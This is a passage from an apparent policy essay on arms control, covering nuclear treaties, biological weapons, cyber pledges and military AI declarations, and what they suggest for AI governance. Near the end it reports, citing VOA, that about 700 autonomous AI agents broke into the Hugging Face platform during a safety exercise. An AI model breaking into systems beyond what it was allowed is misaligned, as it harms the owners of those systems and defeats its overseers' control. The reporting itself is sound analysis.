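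The negotiators knew about this gap. The United States had offered to ban MIRVs, including tests of them, with inspectors to check compliance. The Soviet Union wanted to ban production and deployment but allow tests. Only the United States had tested MIRVs by then, so the American plan would have kept the Soviet Union permanently behind, while the Soviet plan would have let it catch up. Each side rejected the other's plan. A ban had become much harder by the time the Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVs in the mid-1970s.

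Domestic bargaining also pushed money towards weapons that SALT I did not limit. Perkovich explains that an American president usually needs the support of military leaders to get a treaty approved, and that they ask for new weapons in return. Senator Stuart Symington complained in early 1972 that the administration was using the talks to "sandbag the Congress" into buying more arms. A government can therefore agree to limit one weapon and end up with a larger budget for others.

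The ABM Treaty was more successful. While it was in force, both sides continued research but neither built a nationwide missile defence, and the spiral of defences and counter-defences Johnson had described did not develop. The treaty's supporters had also hoped that limiting defences would remove the need for more offensive weapons, but the number of warheads still grew.

### The commission and the Krasnoyarsk radar

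The ABM Treaty set up a Standing Consultative Commission, in which American and Soviet officials met in private at least twice a year to discuss compliance. The commission dealt with several disputes in its early years. When American satellites found extra silos at Soviet missile fields, the Soviet side said they were for launch control, and American analysts came to accept this. When the Soviet Union complained that shelters over American silos blocked its satellites' view, the United States changed the shelters. This fits the earlier view of Schelling and Halperin, who, in Gallagher's summary, saw enforcing an agreement between sovereign states as more like a continued negotiation over what the rules mean and how to fix a breach than like policing.

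The commission failed to resolve a harder case. A large radar deep inside a country can help guide interceptors for a nationwide defence, so the treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on a country's borders, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites spotted a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, hundreds of kilometres from the nearest border and facing across Soviet territory. Moscow said it was for tracking spacecraft. American critics wanted the United States to leave the treaty, or at least to sign nothing new until the Soviet Union had corrected the problem.

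The Reagan administration kept accusing Moscow of violating the treaty, but stayed in it and negotiated the next one. In 1987 the Soviet government let members of the US Congress visit the unfinished radar, and in 1989 its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted the violation and promised to dismantle the site. Egel and Vaynman (2021), in *Reconsidering Arms Control Orthodoxy*, use this case to argue that cheating need not end an agreement or prevent new ones.

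Their other example, SALT II, supports them less well. The United States never ratified this 1979 agreement, but both sides said they would observe it. The Soviet Union breached it too, by developing a new missile, the SS-25, and encrypting test data it was supposed to leave readable. Egel and Vaynman write that neither this nor the radar caused an agreement to collapse. But in 1986 Reagan cited Soviet violations when he announced that SALT II would no longer bind American decisions, and the United States exceeded one of its limits that November. Cheating therefore contributed to the agreement's end, although that end mattered little because the agreement would have run out at the end of 1985 in any case.

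The ABM Treaty ended without any cheating. The United States withdrew in 2002 while, in Perkovich's account, Russia was complying. American officials wanted to build missile defences against states such as Iran and North Korea, which the treaty prevented.

### Inspectors in missile factories

In the early 1980s, negotiators began talks on Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF), land-based missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. These were harder to monitor than the missiles in SALT I because they were small and travelled on trucks, so crews could move them at night and hide them from satellites. A deal that relied on satellites alone for verification would not work.

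The United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Soviet Union refused, arguing that inspectors would learn the strengths and weaknesses of weapons that the treaty did not ban. American officials then saw that the same rule would let Soviet inspectors ask to see American plants that worked on stealth aircraft and radar, and Washington concluded that it could not accept its own proposal. The CIA even recommended having no inspections.

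Both sides changed their minds in the second round of talks, from 1985 to 1987. The American negotiators narrowed their demand to continuous inspection of one missile factory. They planned to install a sensor at its gate to tell whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type, without revealing the design of a permitted one. They knew the Soviet Union could still hide some violations elsewhere but judged that risk acceptable.

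According to memoirs and Politburo records cited by Coe and Vaynman, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals opposed inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence. They concluded that exposure would embarrass the armed forces but hardly change the balance of power. Egel and Vaynman add that earlier Soviet governments had also feared that openness would make their own citizens doubt the system, but that this fear weakened in the mid-1980s.

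The 1987 INF Treaty banned US and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers, and by 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors from each side stayed at one of the other's factories until the treaty's inspection period ended in 2001. When the United States first proposed the ban, few people expected Moscow to accept it. Perkovich cites the proposal as a case in which a hawkish administration had to appear interested in arms control to get Congress to fund new weapons.

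In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a cruise missile that could fly farther than the treaty allowed. American officials later identified it as the 9M729. Russia first denied that the missile existed, then said its range was just under 500 kilometres. Russia also accused the United States of violations, claiming among other things that American missile-defence launchers in Romania could fire banned cruise missiles. Years of meetings did not resolve the dispute, and the United States left the treaty in August 2019.

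Washington detected the problem and complained for years in both disputes, but the Krasnoyarsk violation was corrected, while the INF dispute ended in withdrawal from the treaty. One difference was that the evidence was clearer at Krasnoyarsk. The radar was the size of a large building, couldn't be moved, and broke the rule by its location alone. The argument over the 9M729 was about how far a small mobile missile could fly, and inspectors had left Russia's factories long before. Politics mattered at least as much. Gorbachev wanted further agreements, and the United States had made it clear that the radar stood in the way of a treaty on long-range weapons. By 2019 neither government was working toward a larger deal that the dispute could endanger.

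Each government also had reasons to want to be free of the ban. The treaty bound only the United States and the states that succeeded the Soviet Union, while other countries near Russia acquired missiles in the banned ranges. Perkovich suggests that Moscow may have come to see the 1987 bargain as unfair for reasons like this. American officials pointed out that most of China's missiles would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it.

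### New START and what followed

The New Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (New START), which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed nuclear warheads on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Unlike SALT I, it counted warheads. The two sides regularly exchanged data, which inspectors could check by visiting bases and counting the warheads on a chosen missile. Both countries had met the limits by 2018.

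The inspections stopped before the limits did. The two governments suspended visits in 2020 because of the COVID-19 pandemic and never restarted them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). In February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty without withdrawing, and said it would still keep to its numerical limits. The Moscow Times (2026) reports that President Vladimir Putin blamed Western military support for Ukraine. He also complained that the West was asking to inspect the bases of Russia's nuclear bombers while helping Ukraine to attack them. His complaint illustrates the transparency–security trade-off in wartime.

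In September 2025 Putin offered to observe New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired, if the United States did the same. The offer covered the numerical limits but not verification, as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* notes. President Trump called it a good idea but never formally replied. The American government instead wanted a new agreement that included Russia's tactical nuclear weapons and addressed China's growing arsenal, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. Its chief arms control official, Thomas DiNanno, called Russia's larger stock of tactical weapons, which New START did not cover, an "intolerable disadvantage".

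A few days after New START expired, the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, said that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The limits now depend on informal restraint, without inspections or data exchanges. Satellites can still count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, so each government faces the same problem as in 1972. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated the treaty for the United States, warned the Senate in February 2026 that Russia could move faster than the United States in a race to load extra warheads onto existing missiles.

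Since then, diplomats have held meetings but no negotiations. American and Russian officials met in Geneva on 23 February to discuss a multilateral treaty, and the Americans planned to meet Chinese officials the next day, according to the news agency's report relayed in Fakti.bg's *Reuters*. China's disarmament ambassador had already said that China would not join disarmament talks at this stage and that the two largest nuclear powers had to make cuts first. In March the Trump administration announced a review of American nuclear forces that would consider a larger and more varied arsenal, according to Adevărul's *Arsenalul nuclear al SUA, din nou în discuție*, which cites an article in Foreign Affairs.

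The leaders of the United States, China and Russia met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. They declared that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought, and they promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. They announced no timetable and no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026), and Putin said the declaration set no ambitious goals. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls the promise useful but "woefully insufficient", because the three countries have held a similar dialogue with Britain and France since 2010 without agreeing on any limits.

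Such a dialogue is a confidence-building measure and leaves all three governments free to build weapons. Soon after New START expired, the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* said that Washington and Moscow both seemed poised to deploy more weapons.

Even if the American government wanted a new treaty, it would now find one harder to negotiate and monitor. The Federation of American Scientists points to budget cuts at the State Department, the office for nuclear nonproliferation and the intelligence agencies, whose staff would have to do both.

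### Four causes of failure

Competition moved to weapons outside the limits in almost every case, but this alone did not end any of the treaties. Navies built cruisers, and the superpowers added warheads. Russia developed the nuclear-powered Poseidon torpedo, which New START did not cover, according to The Pulse of NH's *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*. A treaty weakened this way stays in force and its parties comply with it, but it restrains competition less. Rivals can widen the limits, though slowly. The superpowers first capped missiles with multiple warheads in SALT II and did not limit the warheads themselves until 1991, 19 years after SALT I. A compute threshold for AI would have the same weakness if developers found ways to make their models stronger without more compute.

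Cheating did less harm than people often assume. Governments detected most of the serious violations described here but struggled to choose a response. Withdrawal, the standard punishment, also deprives the innocent party of the agreement's benefits. Egel and Vaynman therefore favour treaties with milder penalties built in. They cite the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which let the other parties restore sanctions without leaving the agreement and let Iran regain relief by reversing a violation.

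A shift in the balance of power is more dangerous because a party may then want to leave even if everyone has complied. Perkovich argues that a state at a growing disadvantage under an agreement will start to consider cheating or withdrawing unless the parties adjust the terms. In the 1930s, Japan thought its share no longer matched its ambitions. In 2002, the United States was so much stronger than Russia that it saw little risk in leaving the ABM Treaty.

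China's build-up has upset the balance behind New START. Its arsenal has grown since 2020 from about 200 warheads to over 600, the Los Angeles Times reports. American officials want to deter Russia and China at once, which implies a larger force than either country has. Suppose the United States sought 1,550 warheads to match Russia and another 600 to match China. Russia would then face 2,150 and could demand the same number, and the United States would want 2,750. No set of limits can satisfy both demands, although a government that only wanted enough weapons to retaliate would not need to match anyone.

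New START's limits outlasted its inspections, which ended when political relations broke down. During the war in Ukraine, Russia refused to let American inspectors onto its bases but promised to keep to the treaty's limits for three more years. Letting in an adversary's inspectors has immediate political and military drawbacks, while a state with no urgent need for more warheads gives up little by accepting a cap.

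### Must arms control fail?

In *Why Arms Control Must Fail*, Trachtenberg (2025), a former Pentagon official, attributes all these failures to a single cause, conflict over the international order. He argues that the United States wants to preserve the existing order, while Russia and China want to replace it and will not accept limits that would stop their weapons from serving that aim. In his view, negotiators who treat arms as the source of the conflict are mistaking a result for the cause. He cites the strategist Colin Gray's remark that arms control works best when states need it least. For example, the United States could easily reach an agreement with Britain but does not need one.

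Trachtenberg's main historical evidence is the ABM Treaty. American officials believed that Moscow shared their interest in mutual vulnerability and would build fewer offensive missiles once neither side had defences. Instead, the largest Soviet build-up of weapons able to destroy American missiles came after the treaty. He concludes that the Soviet Union used the treaty to hold back American technology in areas where the Soviets were behind. He also cites a long record of Soviet and Russian cheating.

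The Soviet build-up did happen, and it is good evidence that one limit will not produce general restraint. But the United States also added thousands of warheads in those years, and SALT I permitted both sides to do so. The ABM Treaty restricted only defences, and it largely succeeded at that. Trachtenberg's account of cheating also leaves out that the United States abandoned the ABM Treaty while Russia was complying.

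His premise that an agreement needs shared aims is harder to defend. In Coe and Vaynman's model, even states with opposed aims can both gain from a limit they can monitor. *The Purposes of Arms Control* likewise finds that successful treaties have served several purposes at once, with some supporters seeking stability and others an advantage. The Soviet Union may well have signed the ABM Treaty to slow American technology, but it gave up its own nationwide missile defence in exchange.

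The superpowers also reached agreements during tense periods. In May 1972 Nixon ordered the mining of North Vietnam's ports, where Soviet ships were unloading, and he signed SALT I in Moscow less than three weeks later. The INF Treaty is stronger evidence because the Reagan administration shared much of Trachtenberg's outlook. Gallagher says its officials were convinced that the main danger came from aggressive and untrustworthy Communist leaders, but they still signed a treaty with stricter inspections than any earlier agreement between the superpowers.

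Egel and Vaynman are only partly right to count the INF Treaty as a product of bad relations. The first round of talks collapsed in 1983, when relations were at their worst, and the second succeeded after Gorbachev had begun to change Soviet policy. The two sides negotiated despite the tension, but agreement required a Soviet leader who valued secrecy less. No comparable change has occurred in Moscow or Beijing since New START expired.

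Trachtenberg is therefore wrong that arms control must fail, though he may be right about the next few years. Rivals with opposed aims have agreed to limit their weapons when both expected to gain, and some withdrew once they expected to do better without limits. Trachtenberg does support open and regular communication with Moscow and Beijing, including between armed forces. But he doubts it will reduce tensions, and he warns Washington not to let such talks turn into negotiations.

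## What happened where compliance could hardly be checked?

The treaties on battleships and missiles covered large objects that spies or satellites could count. Governments have also made promises about biological weapons and computer hacking, where outsiders can see much less. Both fields resemble AI in that their tools have peaceful and hostile uses, are easy to hide and are partly in private hands. Most of these promises are still formally in force, but the Soviet Union broke the most important one for years, and for most of that time its rivals could not prove it.

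### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire biological weapons, and to destroy any they have or divert them to peaceful purposes, according to a summary by the United Nations (2025). Whether an activity breaks the ban depends on its purpose. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb, so finding anthrax there is little evidence of a violation.

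The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections. A member that suspects another of cheating can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. This did not worry the United States much. President Nixon had given up American biological weapons in 1969, before the treaty existed, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use.

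The Soviet Union expanded its programme after signing the convention. It set up Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes and factories that worked on weapons alongside ordinary medical products, and the whole programme came to employ tens of thousands of people. Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy head, later recalled believing that the Americans were secretly doing the same. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured former American weapons sites and found no sign of a programme, which was evidence the convention had not provided in its 16 years in force.

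In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States asked for an explanation in March 1980 and got the same answer, which was hard to refute because people do catch anthrax from meat. It was not until 1992 that President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the military was responsible. A team of American and Russian scientists then worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak and found that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant.

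Foreign governments argued for 13 years about the cause of an accident that killed dozens of people in a large city. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, gave Western governments their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme after he defected to Britain in 1989. A defector later did the same for Iraq's programme. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to visit each other's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years, largely over access to Russia's military laboratories.

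### Declarations that few people read

In 1986, while the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak was still unexplained, the convention's members agreed to exchange information every year on their high-security laboratories and on unusual outbreaks of disease. Their stated aim was to reduce "ambiguities, doubts and suspicions". In 1991 they extended the exchange to cover defensive research programmes, past weapons programmes, vaccine plants and national laws, and they have changed it little since.

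The Soviet Union joined the exchange when it began in 1987 but did not reveal its weapons programme. A state already breaking a treaty in secret takes little extra risk by filing a misleading form that nobody can check.

Participation was poor for decades. Shearer, Potter and colleagues (2024), in *BWC confidence-building measures*, found that no more than half the members filed reports in any year before 2021. In an August 2025 briefing transcribed by the United Nations (2025), the head of the convention's support unit told delegates that a record 113 reports were filed in 2024, by about 60 per cent of members. He added that 35 states had never filed, down from 62 in 2020.

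Puscas blamed the gaps more on unwillingness than on a lack of trained staff. Training seems to matter too, since the recent rise came as the support unit trained 1,888 people from 145 member states. Many of the officials who fill in the forms have no legal power to demand information from other ministries. A state that files for the first time after a training course probably had little to hide, so the rise may do little to reassure anyone about the states that cause concern.

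Few governments seem to use the reports. In a survey of about 60 officials at a 2024 workshop, 7 per cent said they regularly read other countries' reports, and 59 per cent said they hardly ever or never did. About two-thirds of the 2025 reports were closed to the public, so outside experts cannot read those instead. Shearer and colleagues note that the convention has no body to analyse the reports. The support unit's head told delegates that the forms were "neither declarations nor a substitute for verification".

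The officials and experts whom Shearer and colleagues interviewed did see some value in the exchange. Several said that gathering the information taught governments about their own laboratories and revealed gaps in their laws. This helps safety at home, but it doesn't show a rival that the laboratories are harmless. Asking for more detail might help reassure a rival, although CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025), a report on the convention's meetings, raises the possibility that fewer states would then file.

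### The failed protocol of 2001

From 1995 the members negotiated a legally binding protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits to laboratories and factories. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001. Its negotiator argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put defence secrets and companies' confidential information at risk.

Together these objections amount to Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off, because visits limited enough for the American biotechnology industry to accept would probably have missed a small weapons laboratory. Supporters of the protocol thought that even imperfect visits would make cheating harder. The talks required consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop them. CBW Events (2025) reports that several delegates wanted to continue and that a different voting rule would have let them.

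The members put verification back on their agenda only in 2022, when they set up a working group to strengthen the convention. In August 2026 the group provisionally agreed its text on confidence-building measures, and delegates had settled 93.5 per cent of the whole draft at least informally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). But none of this binds the members unless they agree on the rest. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) lists controls on the transfer of materials and technology among the issues still in dispute. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without a deal "the whole process risks imploding". The last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026.

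Members disagree about the forms themselves. Russia wants members to declare military laboratories they run in other countries. It has also accused the United States and Ukraine of working on biological weapons. The Arms Control Association's *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* describes these allegations as rejected.

Biological weapons have not spread as many people feared, and CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) gives the convention a major part of the credit. The convention has probably helped make these weapons shameful to own. But germs are also slow and unpredictable in battle, so many states might have done without them anyway. The Soviet case suggests that shame alone does not stop a government that wants the weapons and expects to keep them secret.

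### Hotlines and contact lists for cyber operations

Governments have not tried to ban cyber weapons, and most of their agreements about hacking only provide for communication. In June 2013 the United States and Russia agreed on three measures. Their computer emergency teams would exchange technical information about threats, the centres that already handled nuclear notifications would also pass messages about cyber incidents, and a telephone line would connect senior officials in the White House and the Kremlin.

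A working group was supposed to develop these measures, but the United States suspended the commission it belonged to after Russia seized Crimea in 2014. The message channel survived, and in October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. No evidence emerged that hackers had changed votes, but nobody can show that the warning was the reason. By the time of the warning, Russian hackers had already stolen Democratic Party emails, many of which were public.

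The Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE) adopted 11 voluntary cyber measures in 2013 and added five in 2016. Its 57 members, which include Russia, Ukraine and the United States, agreed among other things to name contact points, consult each other about incidents and share their national strategies. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. As with the Vienna Document, procedures for clearing up misunderstandings did not prevent a deliberate attack.

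The United Nations opened a worldwide directory of cyber contact points in May 2024 and tests it by sending messages to see who replies. The directory solves the problem of finding the right official at night during an attack. But the official who answers may not know who is behind the attack, and if his own government is responsible, he is unlikely to say so.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

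The most ambitious cyber promise was a rule of conduct that Presidents Obama and Xi agreed to in September 2015. Neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property" for economic advantage. The rule did not cover ordinary espionage, so each side could keep hacking the other's ministries and armed forces.

The American security company FireEye recorded a fall in intrusions by China-based groups, from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that China appeared to be keeping its word. However, a senior American official said the government was still assessing compliance, according to NDTV's *Chinese Economic Cyber Espionage Plummets in the US*.

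The timing makes it harder to credit the pledge for the decline in intrusions. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016), which covers 262 intrusions by 72 groups, dates the start of the decline to mid-2014, more than a year before the two presidents met. Intrusions dropped further just before Xi's visit, possibly because Beijing wanted to avoid an embarrassing discovery.

FireEye offers three other explanations. Xi was reorganising the armed forces and cracking down on officers who used state resources for private gain. Researchers had publicly exposed Chinese hacking units from 2013 onwards. The United States had also begun to impose penalties. In May 2014 it indicted five Chinese officers, and a week before the summit newspapers reported that it was preparing sanctions. MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks* reports that John Carlin, who ran the Justice Department's efforts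 against economic espionage, pointed to the indictments. Both the indictments and Xi's reforms fit the start of the decline better than the pledge does.

Hackers may also have become better at hiding. FireEye could see only part of the world's networks, mostly those of its customers. In December 2018 American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and stealing the clients' data, in a campaign that had run since about 2014. One such intrusion can give access to many networks, so the number of intrusions could fall while theft continued.

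Even a perfect count of break-ins would not have settled whether China was complying, because the pledge banned theft and did not mention break-ins. FireEye lists ten cases between late 2015 and mid-2016 in which groups were inside company networks. It reports back doors, stolen passwords and files packed for removal, but it did not see trade secrets leave the network in any of the ten cases during that period. Some of the files concerned navigation software, which has both military and commercial uses, and the pledge still allowed spying for military purposes.

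Whatever restraint there was did not last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed and that its behaviour had worsened over the previous year. The hackers who were charged that December worked with China's civilian intelligence service. It had taken over much of the army's role in this kind of hacking, so the lull may have been partly a side effect of that reorganisation. The threat of sanctions had also weakened by then, because the United States was already imposing tariffs on Chinese goods.

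The pledge probably helped somewhat. It gave American officials a stated rule to cite when they complained, and China sent senior officials to the follow-up talks in 2016. But the threat of punishment seems to have helped more, and the threat worked only because private companies could detect at least some of the hacking.

### How AI compares

| | Biological weapons | Cyber operations | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
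| **Visibility** | Low: the work looks like medical research | Low before an attack, higher once the victim investigates | High for the largest data centres, low for what a model can do |
| **Number of actors** | Few state programmes, many capable laboratories | Many states, contractors and criminals | Few developers of frontier models, many of weaker ones |
| **Value of civilian use** | None for the weapons, great for the research | Great: the same tools help to defend networks | Great: often the same model |
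| **Speed of gaining an advantage** | Years | Months to gain access, minutes to strike | Months to train a model, then very fast to copy it |
| **Fear of harm to the user** | High for contagious germs | Usually low | Disputed |

The purpose of a finished AI model, like that of an anthrax culture, isn't apparent from looking at it. Fujimoto and Benz contrast this with the INF Treaty's missile sensors, which measured neutrons and gave readings that any trained expert could check. Researchers are studying what happens inside AI models, but their methods don't yet give results that all experts would accept. Horowitz and Scharre expect the shift to software to make it harder for governments to judge each other's military strength, although AI that analyses intelligence could make it easier.

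The small number of frontier developers should make AI easier to govern than hacking. FireEye doubted that Beijing directed all 72 groups, since hackers working for Chinese interests included contractors, patriotic volunteers and criminals. A government in that position makes promises for people it only partly controls, and can blame them when someone breaks the promise. The United States and China could each name most of the companies able to build a frontier model, and could bind them by law. This advantage shrinks as weaker developers reach the capabilities that frontier models had a year or two earlier.

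Civilian use is a greater obstacle to restricting AI than to restricting germs. The Biological Weapons Convention bans the use of germs as weapons but leaves research free, so its members gave up almost nothing of civilian value. Governments could ban certain uses of AI in the same way, but such a ban would be hard to check for the same reasons that Vaynman and Volpe placed AI in their "dead zone".

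Late discovery of a violation is more dangerous when the violator can exploit its advantage quickly. Western governments learned the extent of the Soviet biological programme some 15 years after it began to expand. They survived the delay because their nuclear weapons deterred an attack and the biological weapons were of doubtful use. In hacking, the attacker's advantage often disappears once the victim repairs the flaw. But an AI developer could put thousands of copies of a new model to work as soon as training ended, including on building the next model. If that produced a lasting lead, a rival that found out a year late might be unable to respond, though experts disagree about whether a lead would last.

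The main hope for restraint is perhaps that developers fear for themselves, since one that loses control of its AI could be among the victims. The record in biological weapons and cyber operations is discouraging. After the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, the Soviet leadership moved production to Kazakhstan. In 2017 Russian military hackers released a destructive program called NotPetya against Ukraine. It spread around the world and reached companies in Russia, but Russian cyber attacks continued. In both cases officials seem to have treated the harm as an accident to hide or to guard against better next time. A loss of control over AI might be too large to treat this way, but this would restrain a government only if it believed so beforehand.

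### Where the comparison fails

Biological weapons were fairly easy to give up. The United States had renounced them before the Biological Weapons Convention existed, and no government believed that they would decide who led the world economy, as some governments now believe AI will. The convention's partial success may therefore be weak evidence of how a limit on AI would fare.

In another way, the comparison is too pessimistic. AI companies sell access to most of their strong models, so outsiders can test them. Outsiders had no such access to Soviet anthrax. These tests can't prove that a model is safe, and they don't cover models that a company keeps for its own use, but they give rivals far more information than the yearly forms filed under the Biological Weapons Convention did.

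AI differs most from hacking and biological weapons in the physical facilities it needs. Developers now train the strongest models in very large data centres, with tens of thousands of specialised chips that only a few companies can make, although Fujimoto and Benz write that AI advances happen in "small laboratories and computing clusters". Hackers need no facility on the scale of these data centres, and a biological weapons laboratory can fit inside an ordinary drug factory. Satellites can see a large data centre, and officials can trace its chips and electricity, but they cannot tell from this what it is training. The difference may also be temporary, because better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, and a finished model fits on a few storage drives and runs on far fewer chips than it took to train.

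## What have governments agreed on AI, and has it held?

No international agreement limits how capable an AI system may be. Governments have instead agreed on principles for military AI, though support for these has since shrunk. The United States and China have also said that humans must control the use of nuclear weapons. In September 2026 they agreed to set up an incident channel for warning each other of serious AI accidents or attacks, but it is unclear whether the channel works yet.

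### Declarations on military AI

In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in The Hague. Governments there endorsed a short and very general call to use military AI responsibly. The United States published its own Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at the same meeting, and revised it that November so that other states could join.

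| | States that endorsed it | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| **REAIM call to action, The Hague, 2023** | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| **US Political Declaration, 2023** | More than 50 by late 2024 | Yes | No |
| **REAIM blueprint, Seoul, 2024** | About 60 | Yes | No |
| **REAIM text, A Coruña, 2026** | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

Russia has endorsed none of them, and the Dutch hosts did not invite it in 2023.

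The Political Declaration is a list of good practices with no legal force. States that endorse it say they will review new weapons for legality, put senior officials in charge of the most consequential uses and train operators not to trust a machine too readily. They also say they will test systems throughout their service life and keep the ability to switch off one that acts in unintended ways. The February version called for human control over every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons, but the United States dropped this from the November version.

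China endorsed the general text of 2023 but not the more detailed one in Seoul, which included human control of nuclear weapons. At A Coruña in February 2026, the United States did not endorse the text either. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters there that governments faced a prisoner's dilemma because they wanted responsible limits but did not want to restrain themselves while adversaries moved ahead.

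That explanation seems too generous to the states that refused. The measures in the A Coruña text were testing, training, clear chains of command and some sharing of information where national security allowed it. An army that adopted them all would lose little to a rival that did not. The American refusal probably owed more to the Trump administration's general dislike of international rules on AI. China may object more to the forum than to the subject. In November 2026 it issued a joint statement with the Netherlands backing multilateral governance of military AI and a role for the United Nations, according to the Egyptian outlet Sada El-Balad, citing the South China Morning Post.

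None of these texts provides for inspections or regular reports, so nobody can check compliance. Competition has already put pressure on what the Political Declaration asks for. In a January 2026 strategy memorandum, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon that moving too slowly was a bigger risk than imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not quite do what its users intend. In May 2025 he had cut the staff of the office that oversees weapons testing by about half, though he justified this as a way to save money. Neither step clearly breaks the declaration, because it does not say how much testing is enough.

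### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in California in November 2023 to begin government talks on AI. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The American delegation, from the White House and the State Department, raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation, led by a foreign ministry official responsible for relations with North America, objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second round under Biden.

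Since October 2022, US export controls have barred the sale to China of the most advanced American AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The controls impose a limit on China's AI capabilities without its consent. Chinese officials therefore had reason to doubt an American invitation to discuss shared dangers while the United States was trying to slow their industry down. American officials regarded the controls as a matter of national security and would not negotiate over them.

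The Geneva talks didn't require either side to give up anything, so there was nothing to verify or cheat on. They still stalled because one side wanted a concession on another subject. Weisiger sees this kind of linkage as an obstacle to arms control.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Czech report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, from Centrum.cz, describes this agreement as the precedent for a broader promise in 2026. The United States, Britain and France had made the same commitment in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official publicly urged China and Russia to match it.

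The statement covers only the decision to launch. An AI system could still sort the data from warning satellites, estimate how many missiles were coming and recommend a response, and a president with a few minutes to decide might simply accept its advice. Outsiders can't tell how much nuclear states use AI for these tasks, because none of them will let a rival inspect its command system.

The promise may hold anyway, since a leader who let a machine decide would be giving up his own power. But a government that fears a surprise attack on its leaders may be tempted to automate retaliation in case they are killed. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Perimeter, for that purpose. Neither Washington nor Beijing has faced a crisis since 2024 that would test the promise.

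### Why Washington lost interest and then returned

President Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety in January 2025. The next month, at an international AI summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance said the future of AI would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety". The United States and Britain refused to sign the summit's statement, which China signed. The administration's AI plan that July was titled *Winning the Race*. On this view, safety talks could only slow the leading country.

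Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The first two meetings produced an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, along with tariff cuts and new trade and investment bodies, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Accidents gave the governments a specific problem to discuss. VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, cites a case in which nearly 700 autonomous agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If the target had been a Chinese ministry, Beijing could easily have mistaken the break-in for an American attack.

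But the agents broke into Hugging Face in July, two months after the Beijing summit, so the incident can't explain why the talks revived. The thaw in trade relations seems a better explanation. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) describes Trump as relying on personal diplomacy with Xi to steady relations, and AI was one of several subjects on which the two could show progress.

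Trump's opinion of regulation has changed much less. When he agreed to the alert system in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

### One dialogue with two names

American and Chinese officials held the first round of their AI dialogue shortly before the Washington summit, as part of their regular trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which quotes China's commerce ministry. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the two sides.

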